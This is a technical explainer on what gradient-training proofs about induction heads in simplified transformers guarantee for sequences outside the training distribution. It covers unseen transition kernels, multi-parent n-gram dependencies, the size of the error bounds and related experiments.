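# What training-dynamics proofs about induction heads guarantee outside the training distribution

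## What is an induction head, and what would count as generalizing?

An induction head is a small circuit that forms inside transformers, the neural networks behind most large language models. It predicts the next token in a sequence by finding earlier occurrences of the current token and copying what came after them. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. The circuit spans two attention layers. The first copies an earlier token to each position, and the second finds the positions whose copied token matches the current one and outputs the tokens at those positions.

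*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) credits the term to Elhage and colleagues, who found the circuit in 2021 in two-layer, attention-only transformers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then studied 34 models and argued that such circuits might account for most in-context learning, meaning a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. Later evidence weakens that broader claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled induction heads in 12 models while sparing another group of heads, which carry a compressed encoding of the task. In models above a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on tasks taught by a few examples about as much as disabling random heads did. A theorem about induction heads therefore covers only one mechanism, and probably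 not the main one behind learning from examples in a prompt.

Several papers since 2024 follow a simplified transformer through gradient training and prove that it develops an induction head. Each proof assumes a particular distribution of training sequences. Its implications for other sequences depend on how they differ from the training sequences and on exactly what the theorem states.

### Tokens, attention and training

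A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. These are words or pieces of words in a language model, and symbols from a finite alphabet in the theory. The simplest way to represent a token is a one-hot embedding, a vector with one slot per symbol that has a 1 in that token's slot and 0 everywhere else. The inner product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ, which is enough for an induction head to check whether two tokens match.

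Attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention layer gives a score to every position up to and including that one, converts the scores to weights, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. The conversion uses the softmax function, which replaces each score vⱼ among v₁, …, vₙ with exp(vⱼ) / (exp(v₁) + … + exp(vₙ)). The weights are positive and sum to 1. Equal scores give a plain average, and a position whose score is far above the rest gets nearly all the weight.

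Scores computed from tokens alone don't depend on the tokens' positions, so the network also needs a positional encoding. An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector. A relative encoding makes the score depend only on the distance between two positions, so "one back" means the same thing everywhere. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) uses absolute one-hot positions, and *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) uses a relative encoding that covers a fixed window of preceding positions.

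The training sequences come from simple random processes. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. The table of those probabilities is the transition kernel, π, and π(b | a) is the probability that b comes next when the current token is a. In an n-gram model, the next token depends on several earlier ones. Nichani and colleagues have each token depend on the previous n − 1 tokens, while Chen and colleagues use the previous n. The earlier positions that a token depends on are its parents, and the dependency graph records the parents of every token. In a Markov chain, every token has one parent, the token just before it.

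Nichani and colleagues use the same dependency graph for all training sequences but draw a new kernel for each sequence from a fixed distribution, the prior over kernels. Because the kernel changes, memorizing which token tends to follow which doesn't help. The network has to estimate the kernel in context, from the sequence itself.

Training here means gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Theorists often idealize this in two ways. Gradient flow makes the steps infinitely small, which turns training into a differential equation. The population loss averages over the whole data distribution, as if training data were infinite.

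### The circuit on six tokens

A model is given the sequence A B C A C A and must predict the seventh token. Its first layer copies each token to the position after it.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | C | A |
| Copied token | none | A | B | C | A | C |
| Does the copy match the final A? | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Each position now holds its own token and a copy of the token before it. At position 6, the second layer compares the current token, A, with the copied tokens and finds matches at positions 2 and 5, which both come right after an A. If all the attention goes to these two positions, each gets weight 1/2, and the output is the average of their own tokens, which puts 1/2 on B, 1/2 on C and 0 on A.

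That output is a ratio of counts:

estimate of π(s′ | A) = (times s′ followed A) / (times anything followed A)

Suppose A has appeared twice so far, followed once by B and once by C. A circuit that averages over these successors gives B and C a probability of one half each. As the sequence grows, these ratios converge to the true transition kernel. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) calls such a circuit a "statistical induction head", as opposed to one that copies from a single earlier occurrence.

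A trained network only approximates the hard matching. Suppose a match scores β and everything else scores 0, where β is the attention sharpness that the second layer learns. At β = 0, all six positions share the attention equally, so the output is each token's frequency in the sequence, which is 0.50 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.33 for C. At β = 2, the three values are 0.16, 0.39 and 0.45. At β = 5, they are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, close to the exact count. Much of training consists of β increasing.

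Even a perfect circuit makes errors when it has few observations to estimate from. If the true probability of B after A is 1/2, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.35 after two occurrences of A and 0.05 after a hundred. And if the final token has never appeared before, there is nothing to count, so all the scores tie and the head falls back on overall frequencies. Any bound on the error has to allow for both cases.

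The other concerns position 1, which has no predecessor. In the construction of Nichani and colleagues, a position without a parent averages over everything up to and including itself, so position 1 copies its own A and becomes a false match. This badly distorts the estimate on six tokens (a third each for A, B and C) but hardly matters on thousands, which is one reason the theorems are about long sequences.

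The arithmetic didn't use a stored table of which token follows which. Olsson and colleagues concluded in 2022 that because the rule holds for any A and B, an induction head can work to some extent on text unlike its training data, provided that patterns from early in the sequence continue later in it. This intuition is sound for the idealized circuit, but it leaves open which departures from the training data the circuit works under, and whether training produces the idealized circuit at all.

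### Four ways for test data to differ

A **new transition kernel** is a distribution shift only if the training prior never produces it. Every training sequence already has its own kernel, so a fresh draw from the same prior is ordinary test data. But if every training kernel was close to uniform, a test kernel that sends A to B 95% of the time is out of distribution. The counting rule still works on that kernel, provided that the final token appears often enough in the sequence to count what follows it.

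A new dependency graph is much more damaging. Suppose the six tokens above come from a process in which each token depends on the one two places back. The seventh token then depends on position 5, which is C. The only earlier token with C two places before it is position 5 itself, also C, so the correct count gives C all the probability. A head whose first layer copies the immediately preceding token still predicts half B and half C, because it counts the wrong pairs even when its weights do that copying perfectly.

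Whether it makes sense to ask if a model generalizes to a new length depends on its positional encoding. The first layer of Nichani and colleagues' model holds a separate score for every pair of positions up to the training length T, so it has no trained row for position T + 1. A relative encoding doesn't have this gap. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on a range of tasks and found that the positional encoding strongly affected whether they handled longer inputs, and that different tasks needed different encodings.

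New tokens are symbols that never occurred in training. Nichani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues fix the alphabet in advance, so their theorems have no room for one. It is tempting to think that an induction head would copy an unfamiliar symbol as readily as a familiar one, and for the idealized circuit that is true. Ordinary training gets in the way. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, looked at the unembeddings, the vectors that the last layer uses to score each possible output token. They proved that for two tokens absent from the training data, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between the unembeddings by at most

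1 − λη + ηr²p,

where η is the step size, λ the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), r a bound on the size of the vectors entering the last layer, and p the largest probability that the model still gives either token on any training example. Once the model fits its data well, p is close to 0, the factor drops below 1, and the two vectors shrink together step after step. A network might then attend to exactly the right position and still be unable to tell which of two unseen symbols to output. The proof is for plain and stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, but Lazić and colleagues saw the same collapse with the optimizer that most practitioners use, and in Google's open Gemma 3 models, which have 99 deliberately unused tokens.

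*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that a kernel version of the transformer, a simplified model that is easier to analyse, generalizes to unseen symbols. Induction heads output symbols, but Lazić and colleagues point out that the paper's encouraging results are for tasks with a numerical answer, and that outputting an unseen symbol is considerably harder.

### Four kinds of claim

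Papers on induction heads with similar titles prove quite different things. The weakest results for present purposes are about representation. They show that some setting of the weights makes a transformer carry out the task, as the six-token calculation does informally. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough to represent induction heads for Markov chains of any order. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot do the basic task unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can.

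A convergence claim is that training, from a stated starting point, arrives at the circuit. Chen and colleagues' main theorem is a convergence claim. It shows that gradient flow on their model approaches a limit that performs a generalized induction head, which matches on several earlier tokens instead of one. A loss claim is that the trained model predicts nearly as well as possible on data like its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) guarantee bounds the trained model's error on sequences that the training distribution does not produce. For new kernels, the guarantee would be roughly that for every kernel π̃ in some stated class, with high probability over the sequence, each probability that the model outputs is within ε of the corresponding entry of π̃.

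Only an OOD guarantee answers the question of what happens elsewhere, and none of the other claims delivers one by itself.

A representation result shows that good weights exist, but not that training will find them. Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories of transformer ability with what trained transformers did. The theories were much more accurate when they predicted that a task would be hard than when they predicted it would be easy. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this partly to hand-built constructions, which training is not guaranteed to reach. For example, some of the theories class parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, as easy, yet the transformers failed to fit even their training data. Altabaa and colleagues interpret this failure as an optimization barrier rather than a limit on what the network can express.

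Low loss on training-like data looks more promising, and a small example sinks it. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, study sequences in which a special trigger token appears twice, and the model must output whatever followed it the first time. In their training data the stretch of filler before the first trigger is as long as the stretch between the trigger-output pair and the second trigger. With two filler tokens in each stretch, the sequence is

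x x t o x x t

and the answer, o, stands at position 4 of 7. With ℓ filler tokens in each stretch the second trigger stands at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer at ℓ + 2, which is always (T + 1)/2. A model can therefore ignore the tokens entirely, look at the middle position, and score 100% on the training data. Now move one filler token from the front to the second stretch:

x t o x x x t

The middle position holds filler, so a model that looks there outputs the filler, while an induction head still outputs o. Kawata and colleagues call looking at the middle a positional shortcut. The two solutions are equally accurate on the training distribution, so we can't tell them apart by measuring accuracy there.

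Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer transformer to continue repeated segments of 10 to 19 tokens, in sequences where some of the 64 symbols were far more common than others. They tested it on segments of 25 tokens with all symbols equally common. Early in training, the error fell on data like the training set but not on the shifted data, because the network had learned only which symbols were frequent. Both errors dropped later, when the two layers began to work together. A one-layer network never got past the early phase. Because the test changed both segment length and symbol frequency, the experiment doesn't show which change was harder to handle.

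Even without a shortcut, loss is not enough, because the population loss is an average over the prior. Leaving aside a small constant that the proofs add for stability, the gap between the model's loss and the best possible loss is never negative for any kernel. So if the gap averages 0.001, at most 1% of kernels drawn from the prior can have a gap above 0.1. This is useful for typical kernels, but it gives no bound for a kernel that the prior never produces, since such a kernel never enters the average.

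Convergence theorems come closest to guaranteeing generalization. If a theorem identifies the weights that training approaches, we can work out what a model with those weights does on a new sequence, and the existing OOD guarantees start this way. But training may converge to the wrong algorithm. Kawata and colleagues prove that when the training sequences vary too little in their spacing, training produces a model that fails on some sequences with other spacings. Even the right algorithm can fail on data with a different structure. If each token depends on the one two positions back, the odd and even positions form two separate chains. On a long enough sequence, a head that counts adjacent pairs will then end up predicting the overall frequency of each token, and more context will not help.

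So proving generalization requires a second argument, about the test data, in addition to a convergence theorem. Nichani and colleagues give a separate theorem for each step. The first establishes convergence and low loss under the training prior, and the second bounds the error for a new kernel, provided none of its transitions is too rare.

Even guarantees that do hold out of distribution define error differently. Kawata and colleagues require the top-ranked token to be correct for every spacing of the triggers that fits within a maximum length. Nichani and colleagues bound the error in every output probability, but the bound holds with probability 0.99 over the random test sequence, and only for sequences with the same dependency graph and length as those used in training.

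## What has been proved for sequences with unseen transition probabilities?

Nichani and colleagues prove most of what their guarantee for unseen kernels requires in the first of their two theorems, which is on convergence. The guarantee then takes only a few more lines to prove.

### The task and the model

Fix a length T, an alphabet of S symbols, and a dependency graph in which each position has at most one parent, always an earlier position. Such a graph is a collection of trees. Most theory on how transformers learn graph structure has kept to trees and Markov models, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025). Four steps generate each training example:

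1. Draw a kernel π from the prior.
2. Fill positions 1 to T − 1 in order. If a position has a parent, draw its token from π(· | parent's token). If it has none, it is a root, and its token comes from the stationary distribution μ, the long-run frequency of each symbol under π.
3. Draw the token at position T uniformly from the S symbols, ignoring everything before it.
4. Draw the target from π(· | token at T).

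The graph can be that of an ordinary Markov chain, or each even position can depend on the odd one before it, like a list of questions and answers. The uniform draw in step 3 gives every row of the kernel the same weight in the loss, including the rows for rare symbols.

The model is a reduced transformer. Write X for the T × S matrix whose rows are the one-hot tokens, and x_T for the last token. The output is

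f = Xᵀ softmax( softmax(A⁽¹⁾) X A⁽²⁾ᵀ x_T )

In the formula, A⁽¹⁾ is a T × T table of scores between positions. The copying layer, softmax(A⁽¹⁾)X, gives each position a weighted average of the tokens up to and including its own. A⁽²⁾ is an S × S table of scores between symbols, used to compare each copied token with the last token. The outer softmax turns those comparisons into attention weights, and multiplying by Xᵀ averages the tokens using those weights. If softmax(A⁽¹⁾) puts all its weight on parents and A⁽²⁾ is a large multiple of the identity matrix, the model is a counting induction head.

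Only A⁽¹⁾ and A⁽²⁾ are trainable. Nichani and colleagues chose this reduced model after training a full two-layer disentangled transformer, whose layers append their outputs to the running representation instead of adding them. With S = 10 and T = 20, all weights outside three blocks stayed small. The reduced model sets those weights to zero and the output block to the identity.

Training starts with A⁽¹⁾ = 0, so each position averages over all positions so far, and A⁽²⁾ = β₀I for a tiny β₀. Gradient descent on the population loss then updates only A⁽¹⁾ in the first stage and only A⁽²⁾ in the second. Ordinary training updates both layers together.

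### What the prior has to satisfy

The theorem needs four properties of the prior, with a single number γ > 0 controlling the first two:

- Every entry of every kernel is above γ/S.
- The current token carries some information about the next one. Formally, Σₛ ‖π(· | s) − μ‖² ≥ γ²/S.
- Relabelling the symbols leaves the prior unchanged.
- The average kernel is uniform, so the mean of π(s′ | s) over the prior is 1/S for every pair of symbols.

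The entries of a row average 1/S, so γ is the lower bound on each entry as a fraction of the uniform value. At γ = 1, every kernel would have to be uniform. At γ = 0.5 with ten symbols, no entry can be below 0.05, so none can be above 0.55. A mild condition on the graph also requires at least a fraction γ of the positions to have a parent.

Of the last two properties, symmetry is mostly a convenience, but the uniform average is more than that, as the gradient shows.

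### How the first layer finds the parents

While β₀ is close to zero, the second layer's attention is almost flat, and the model just outputs each symbol's overall frequency. Gradient descent on A⁽¹⁾ then depends on one quantity for each pair of positions i and j:

gᵢⱼ = E_π[ Σ π(s′ | s) / μ(s′) · P(token at j is s, token at i is s′) ] − 1

The sum runs over all pairs of symbols s and s′. Gradient descent raises position i's score for position j when gᵢⱼ is above the current attention-weighted average for position i, so the position with the largest g comes to have the highest score.

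If j is the true parent of i, the joint probability is μ(s)π(s′ | s), and the formula becomes

E_π[ Σ μ(s) π(s′ | s)² / μ(s′) ] − 1

This is the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens given the kernel. It is zero if they are independent and grows with the strength of their dependence.

For any other position j, Nichani and colleagues bound gᵢⱼ by the average of two chi-squared mutual informations, one between token i and its parent and the other between token i and token j. By the data processing inequality, if W affects Z only through Y, then W cannot carry more information about Z than Y does. Here, every path from j to i in the tree other than a direct link has at least two steps, and because the kernel's entries have a floor, each extra step multiplies the information by at most 1 − γ. The parent's g is therefore larger than any other by at least γ³/(2S). Its lead grows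 until position i gives its parent nearly all the attention. Roots have g = 0 everywhere, so they keep averaging.

For example, if the kernel of a two-symbol chain repeats the current symbol with probability q and switches otherwise, the formula gives λᵏ⁺¹ for the position k places back, where λ = 2q − 1. One possible prior gives equal probability to two kernels, one with q = 0.9 and one with q = 0.1.

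| Places back | 0 (itself) | 1 (parent) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g when q = 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| g when q = 0.1 | −0.80 | 0.64 | −0.51 | 0.41 | −0.33 |
| Average over the prior | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |

The parent has the largest value on average, as the theorem requires. But if every training kernel were like the one in the q = 0.9 row, the position itself would have the largest value, and the first layer would learn to copy each token onto its own position. The second layer would then attend to earlier copies of A and output A again, which is the wrong prediction on a test kernel that usually switches symbols.

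The same thing happens for any prior made only of two-symbol kernels that tend to repeat, because λ is larger than λ² whenever λ is between 0 and 1. The uniform-average assumption prevents this by making the average g of a position with itself exactly zero. The training kernels must average to uniform, although the test kernel can be as lopsided as the floor allows.

### How the second layer sharpens

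Because the prior is symmetric across symbols, A⁽²⁾ stays a multiple of the identity plus a constant during the second stage. The constant shifts every score equally, so it does not change the softmax output, and the stage can be described by a single number, the attention sharpness β.

Nichani and colleagues show that the push on β approximately equals another measure of dependence between a token and its parent, so it is positive. They prove that the push is at least γ⁸S⁻⁶e^(−2β)/4 as long as e^β is at most a constant times T_eff^(1/12) / (log T)^(1/6), where T_eff is the effective sequence length defined below. At that limit, β is of order log T_eff and the theorem's training run ends, because the error terms in the proof could become as large as the push, not because training must stall.

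### The two theorems

The effective sequence length T_eff is T divided by the largest number of leaves in any one tree of the dependency graph. A Markov chain has one leaf, so T_eff = T, and the same goes for the question-and-answer graph. If every other token depended on the first, T_eff would be about 1 however long the sequence. This makes sense because such a sequence contains samples from only one row of the kernel.

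Theorem 1 assumes the conditions above and a T_eff larger than some polynomial in 1/γ and S. Then there are step sizes, numbers of steps and a small stabilizing constant in the loss for which the trained model satisfies

loss − best possible loss ≲ log T / T_eff^(cγ)

and every position with a parent gives that parent a first-layer weight of at least 1 − O(1/T). The best possible loss is that of a predictor that knows π. The constant c > 0 does not depend on γ or S, while the symbol ≲ hides a factor that is polynomial in 1/γ and S.

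Theorem 2 takes the model that comes out of this training. Let π̃ be any kernel with all entries at least γ/S, for the same γ as in training, and generate a sequence from π̃ by steps 2 to 4 of the task. Then with probability at least 0.99 over the sequence,

max over s′ of | f(s′) − π̃(s′ | s_T) | ≲ log T / T_eff^(cγ)

where s_T is the last token.

The test kernel doesn't have to resemble a typical draw from the prior or satisfy the other three conditions. For example, the two-kernel prior in the table meets all four conditions with γ just below 0.2. For long enough sequences, the guarantee for a model trained only on "repeat 90% of the time" and "switch 90% of the time" therefore covers every two-symbol kernel whose entries are at least 0.1. One such kernel goes from A to B 30% of the time and from B to B 85% of the time.

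The guarantee applies to each kernel separately. For each kernel, up to one sequence in a hundred can have a large error, and these sequences may differ from kernel to kernel. Training adds no randomness, because the model starts from fixed weights and descends the population loss.

The figure 0.99 comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its mean. The proof bounds the mean squared error for each pair of symbols and allows it to be 100S² times larger, which makes the total chance of failure at most 1%. In terms of the error itself, that is a factor of 10S. (The last line of the printed proof leaves out a square root. Restoring it changes the constant c but not the form of the result.)

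### Why the training prior drops out

After training, the weights contain the dependency graph and the sharpness β, and nothing about which kernels were common. We can see what this does by rearranging an expression from the proof. On a long Markov chain with kernel π̃ and stationary distribution μ̃, when the last token is s, the model's output is close to

(1 − w) · π̃(s′ | s) + w · μ̃(s′), where w = 1 / (1 + (e^β − 1) μ̃(s))

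The model's prediction mixes the right answer with the overall symbol frequencies, and w is the share given to the frequencies. As β grows, w goes to zero. Both the right answer and the frequencies come from the test sequence. The prior influenced how training reached these weights, but it does not appear in the formula.

The proof must still show that the counts in a sequence settle near their expected values, and this step uses only the lower bound on π̃. The bound ensures that every symbol appears with frequency at least γ/S, so there are occurrences of each symbol to count. It also makes the dependence on past symbols fade quickly, so distant parts of the sequence behave almost like independent samples.

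Theorem 1 relies on the same calculation. Its proof bounds the error for one kernel at a time and then averages over the prior, so in this setting generalizing to new kernels is no harder than predicting well on the training distribution. The only difficulties were showing that training reaches a counting circuit and choosing a model that can represent almost nothing else.

The theorem still applies only if the test sequence has the same graph, length and alphabet as the training sequences, and a single kernel governs the whole test sequence.

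The result assumes that the last token is drawn uniformly, but the proof bounds the error for all S possible last tokens at once, so the result should hold for almost any way of choosing that token.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves a closely related result for first-order Markov chains. Its model uses relative positions, with one trainable score per distance in the first layer and a single trainable scale in the second. The proof makes the same assumptions about the prior, uses the same two training stages and gets the same rate, again with a version for any test kernel whose entries are at least γ/S. The argument therefore doesn't depend on absolute positions or on the disentangled design. The result is only a limited independent check, because the analysis also assumes that the layer between the two attention layers already works perfectly.

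### How strong is the bound?

The rate log T / T_eff^(cγ) goes to zero as sequences get longer, but how fast depends heavily on γ, which is in the exponent. The theorem gives no value for c. If c and the hidden constant are both 1, the bound for a Markov chain with T = 10,000 is about 0.09 when γ = 0.5. When γ = 0.1, it is about 3.7, which is vacuous because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

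Setting c = 1 is generous. The last step in the proof of Theorem 1 has the rate (log² T / T_eff)^(γ/24), so c is 1/24, and the bound for new kernels has the same exponent. The table compares c = 1 with c = 1/24, with the hidden constant set to 1 throughout.

| T | γ = 0.5, c = 1 | γ = 0.1, c = 1 | γ = 0.5, rate from the proof | γ = 0.1, rate from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 3.7 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
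| 1 million | 0.014 | 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 1 billion | 0.0007 | 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Even in the favourable case for c, the bound for γ = 0.1 stays above 1 until T is around 3 × 10¹⁵. With the rate from the proof and γ = 0.5, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes a sequence of more than 10⁵⁰ tokens.

For ordinary Markov chains, γ can be removed from the exponent. It appears there because of the roots. A root holds an average of the tokens before it, so its second-layer score is about β times the frequency of the last token, which is nearly as high as the score of a true match if that token is very common. A Markov chain has only two roots, the first position and the last, so the same steps give an error of order T^(−1/12), up to logarithms, with γ only in the constant. This improves the bound for small γ, although T^(−1/12) is still 0.46 at T = 10,000.

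With ten equally common symbols, T = 10,000, and e^β set to T^(1/12) (ignoring the constant and the logarithm), e^β is about 2.2, so a matching position gets little more than twice the attention of a non-matching one. The blend formula then gives a w of about 0.9. At the sharpness the proof guarantees for this length, the model's output is therefore about nine parts overall frequency to one part transition probability. Reducing w to 0.1 would require T of about 3 × 10²³.

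The required "polynomial in 1/γ and S" can be large. With S = 10 and γ = 0.5, the second-stage argument applies only when T exceeds 10³⁷, even if its hidden constants are all 1.

None of this shows that the circuit needs sequences that long. Constants in proofs of this kind are usually far from tight, and Nichani and colleagues saw the predicted weight pattern in models trained on sequences of 20 tokens. But their experiments examine the learned weights, not the error on kernels from outside the prior. The theorem is best read as a statement about the limit of long sequences, and it doesn't support an error estimate for any particular model.

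The size of γ also determines what share of kernels the theorem covers. If we draw every row of a kernel uniformly from all probability vectors (a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1), the chance that all the entries are above γ/S is (1 − γ)^(S(S−1)). With γ = 0.1, that is 81% of kernels for two symbols and about one in 13,000 for ten.

Nichani and colleagues remark that such Dirichlet priors satisfy their conditions with probability 0.99 for some constant γ. That's true for fixed S, but at S = 10, γ is about 0.0001, so T^γ is practically 1 at any realistic sequence length. Strictly speaking, a Dirichlet prior doesn't meet the conditions at all, because they must hold for every kernel, and a kernel drawn from a Dirichlet prior can have entries arbitrarily close to zero.

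A smaller γ covers more test kernels but weakens the bound. A kernel on ten symbols that sends A to B 95% of the time is covered only if γ is below about 0.056, and at that value even the c = 1 rate stays above 1 until T passes 10³⁴.

### Kernels with zeros

Because γ must be positive, no transition probability can be exactly zero, so the theorem excludes every deterministic kernel. This exclusion matters because deterministic copying is the standard example of what an induction head does.

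The estimator may still work on kernels with zero entries. Suppose A always leads to B, B to C, and C back to A. Every A is followed by B, so the count is exactly right. With β = 5, the blend formula gives w = 0.02, and the model puts about 0.99 on the correct symbol. The only error is the remaining probability, about 0.01, which the model puts on transitions that never happen.

Other kernels with zeros make the estimator fail. If every symbol is always followed by itself, the sequence is one symbol repeated. The last token is drawn uniformly, so it is usually a different symbol that has not appeared before, and the model has nothing to count. The floor excludes both this case and the harmless one. A sharper theorem could instead assume that the last token occurs often enough in the sequence, which is closer to what the estimator requires.

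Experiments by Nichani and colleagues give some indirect support for this. In the single-parent experiments, they drew kernels from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1 over ten symbols. About half the entries of such a kernel are below 0.001, so the training data were far outside the theorem's useful range, but the first layer still learned the dependency graph.

### Do trained transformers ignore the prior?

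The reduced model can retain little information about the training prior. A fuller transformer has more room to store it, and doing so can improve its predictions. When a symbol has appeared only a few times, the best guess about what follows it depends on which transition kernels are common.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, work out one way in which this happens. Many transformers put a special marker at the start of every sequence. In their construction, the second attention layer gives this marker a fixed amount of attention, which has the same effect as adding a constant to every count. For a Dirichlet prior with parameter α, adding α is exactly the right correction, and the best possible prediction is

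(α + times s′ followed s) / (Sα + times anything followed s)

D'Angelo and colleagues found that transformers trained with the marker matched this predictor when the rows of the kernel were independent Dirichlet draws. Those models therefore store part of the training prior, α, in their weights.

This matters less as the counts grow. Suppose there are ten symbols, and A has appeared 10 times, followed by B in 5 of them. The plain count gives B a probability of 0.50. With α = 0.1 the prediction is 0.46, and with α = 1 it is 0.30. After 1,000 appearances of A and 500 Bs, all three are within 0.005 of each other. A model of this kind could satisfy a guarantee like Theorem 2 for long sequences and still be noticeably wrong on short ones from an unfamiliar prior.

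Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) tested transformers directly on unfamiliar priors in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on 1,000-token chains with 30 symbols, drawing the kernels from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1, and tested them on kernels drawn with other values of α. The models did very well near the training value, but their error rose significantly as α increased and the kernels became more even. An estimator that used the counts and the correct α had roughly constant error throughout. The theorem therefore establishes prior-independence for the reduced model, but not for transformers in general.

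Lepage and colleagues conclude that the new statistics perturb the model, but part of the rise may occur because the α it learned doesn't suit the new kernels. In 1,000 tokens, each of the 30 symbols appears about 33 times on average, which is roughly one observation for each possible successor. With so little data, the choice of α matters a lot, and a model that had correctly learned to add 0.1 to each count would do worse on kernels that call for adding 1. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from a breakdown of the counting itself.

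Lepage and colleagues also gave each sequence fresh random vectors for its symbols, so that the model couldn't learn anything specific to a particular symbol. These models were slightly worse near α = 0.1, but their error grew less at larger α. The models also had four layers instead of two and trained for twice as many steps, although they report that the larger configuration brought no improvement with ordinary learned symbol vectors.

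## What has been proved when each token depends on several earlier ones?

When every token has one parent, the first layer only has to learn how far back to look, but with several parents, training also has to determine how many earlier tokens the head should match on. Matching on more tokens is not always better, because longer matches are rarer and leave the head with fewer examples to count. In 1,000 tokens over ten equally common symbols, a particular symbol appears about 100 times, a particular pair about 10 times and a particular triple about once.

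Chen and colleagues prove that gradient flow on a simplified transformer selects a set of lags, or numbers of places back, by a definite rule, and that the trained model converges to an estimator that counts matches on those lags. The paper has no theorem about out-of-distribution behavior, and its results on new lengths and priors are experimental.

### The task and the model

Each token depends on the tokens at n fixed lags, the largest of which is rₙ. The lags need not be consecutive and could be 1 and 4, for example. Each sequence has its own kernel, drawn from the prior, and the model reads L tokens and predicts the next one. The alphabet size is written d, because S now stands for a set of lags. Nichani and colleagues had to redraw the last token uniformly before the prediction, but Chen and colleagues drop that step.

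The first layer has M copying heads. Each head outputs a weighted average of the M tokens before a position, with weights set by one trainable score per lag. If head h puts all its weight on lag h, it copies the token h places back.

A feed-forward layer then builds features from the copied tokens. It has one trainable coefficient, c_S, for every set S of at most D lags. The features are products, so comparing two positions on the features for S gives 1 if their copied tokens agree at every lag in S, and 0 if any of them differ. After normalization, what matters is each set's share, p_S = c_S² / (sum of all the c²). When the heads copy cleanly, the similarity between an earlier position l and the position to be predicted is

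s_l = Σ p_S · 1[the tokens at every lag in S agree]

where the sum runs over all the sets. The second attention layer multiplies these similarities by one trainable number, the sharpness a, applies the softmax and averages the tokens at the earlier positions.

With M = 3 and D = 2, the model has 17 trainable numbers, whatever the size of the alphabet: nine position scores, seven coefficients (including one for the empty set) and the parameter a. None of them is specific to one symbol, so the model can't learn which symbols to compare or memorize which symbol tends to follow which.

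The window starts one place back, so no position can copy its own token. This rules out the self-copying failure described in the previous section, so Chen and colleagues don't need the training kernels to average to uniform.

### The generalized induction head

The model approaches an estimator called the generalized induction head (GIH). Given a set of lags S*, called the information set, the GIH finds every earlier position whose tokens at those lags match those of the position to be predicted, and averages the tokens at the matching positions. If it finds no match, it outputs the overall token frequencies.

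The sequence B A C A A B B A ends in a B followed by an A. To predict the ninth token, a head that matches on lag 1 alone finds three earlier tokens that followed an A (C, A and B) and gives each a probability of one third. A head that matches on lags 1 and 2 finds only one earlier B A, which was followed by C, so it gives C a probability of 1. If both lags are parents, the second head uses the right rule but has only one observation to estimate from.

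### How training selects the lags

Training starts with a tiny a, so the attention is almost flat and the model outputs overall frequencies. Increasing c_S moves a little attention towards positions that match on S. How much this lowers the loss depends on how well a match on S predicts the next token, and on how often matches occur. Chen and colleagues work this out as

rate of growth of log c_S² ≈ (4a / C) · Ĩ(S) − (a term that is the same for every S)

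where C is the sum of all the c², which stays constant, and

Ĩ(S) = E_π[ Σ μ(z)² · ( Σ μ(e | z)² / μ(e) − 1 ) ]

The outer sum runs over the possible tokens z at the lags in S, and the inner sum over the possible next tokens e. The inner bracket measures how far knowing z shifts the prediction from the overall frequencies. With only one factor of μ(z), the formula would be the ordinary chi-squared mutual information, I(S). The second factor of μ(z) is the probability that another position has the same tokens at those lags. S* is the set with the largest Ĩ(S), and it grows fastest.

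Chen and colleagues interpret the extra factor as a complexity penalty that balances the information in a longer match against its rarity. But the formula doesn't contain the sequence length L, so it selects the same set of lags for a thousand tokens as for a billion. A good estimator can match on more lags in a longer sequence, because even rare contexts recur. The formula identifies the change that lowers the loss fastest while attention is nearly uniform, and the resulting estimator isn't necessarily the best one available at the end of training.

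### The convergence theorem, stage by stage

The theorem assumes that every entry of every training kernel is at least some γ > 0, that the chains' dependence on their past decays at a minimum rate, that S* is the unique maximizer, and that L is large enough. The initial sharpness must be at most of order L^(−3/2).

There is also a condition on the copying heads, and it is a strong one. Head h must start out favouring lag h by a margin that the theorem specifies. For M = 3, the margin means that each head gives at least 98.9% of its attention to its own lag before training begins. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how heads come to copy different tokens. It explains how training chooses among heads that already do. (In Chen and colleagues' own staged simulation the initial share was 91%, less than the theorem requires.)

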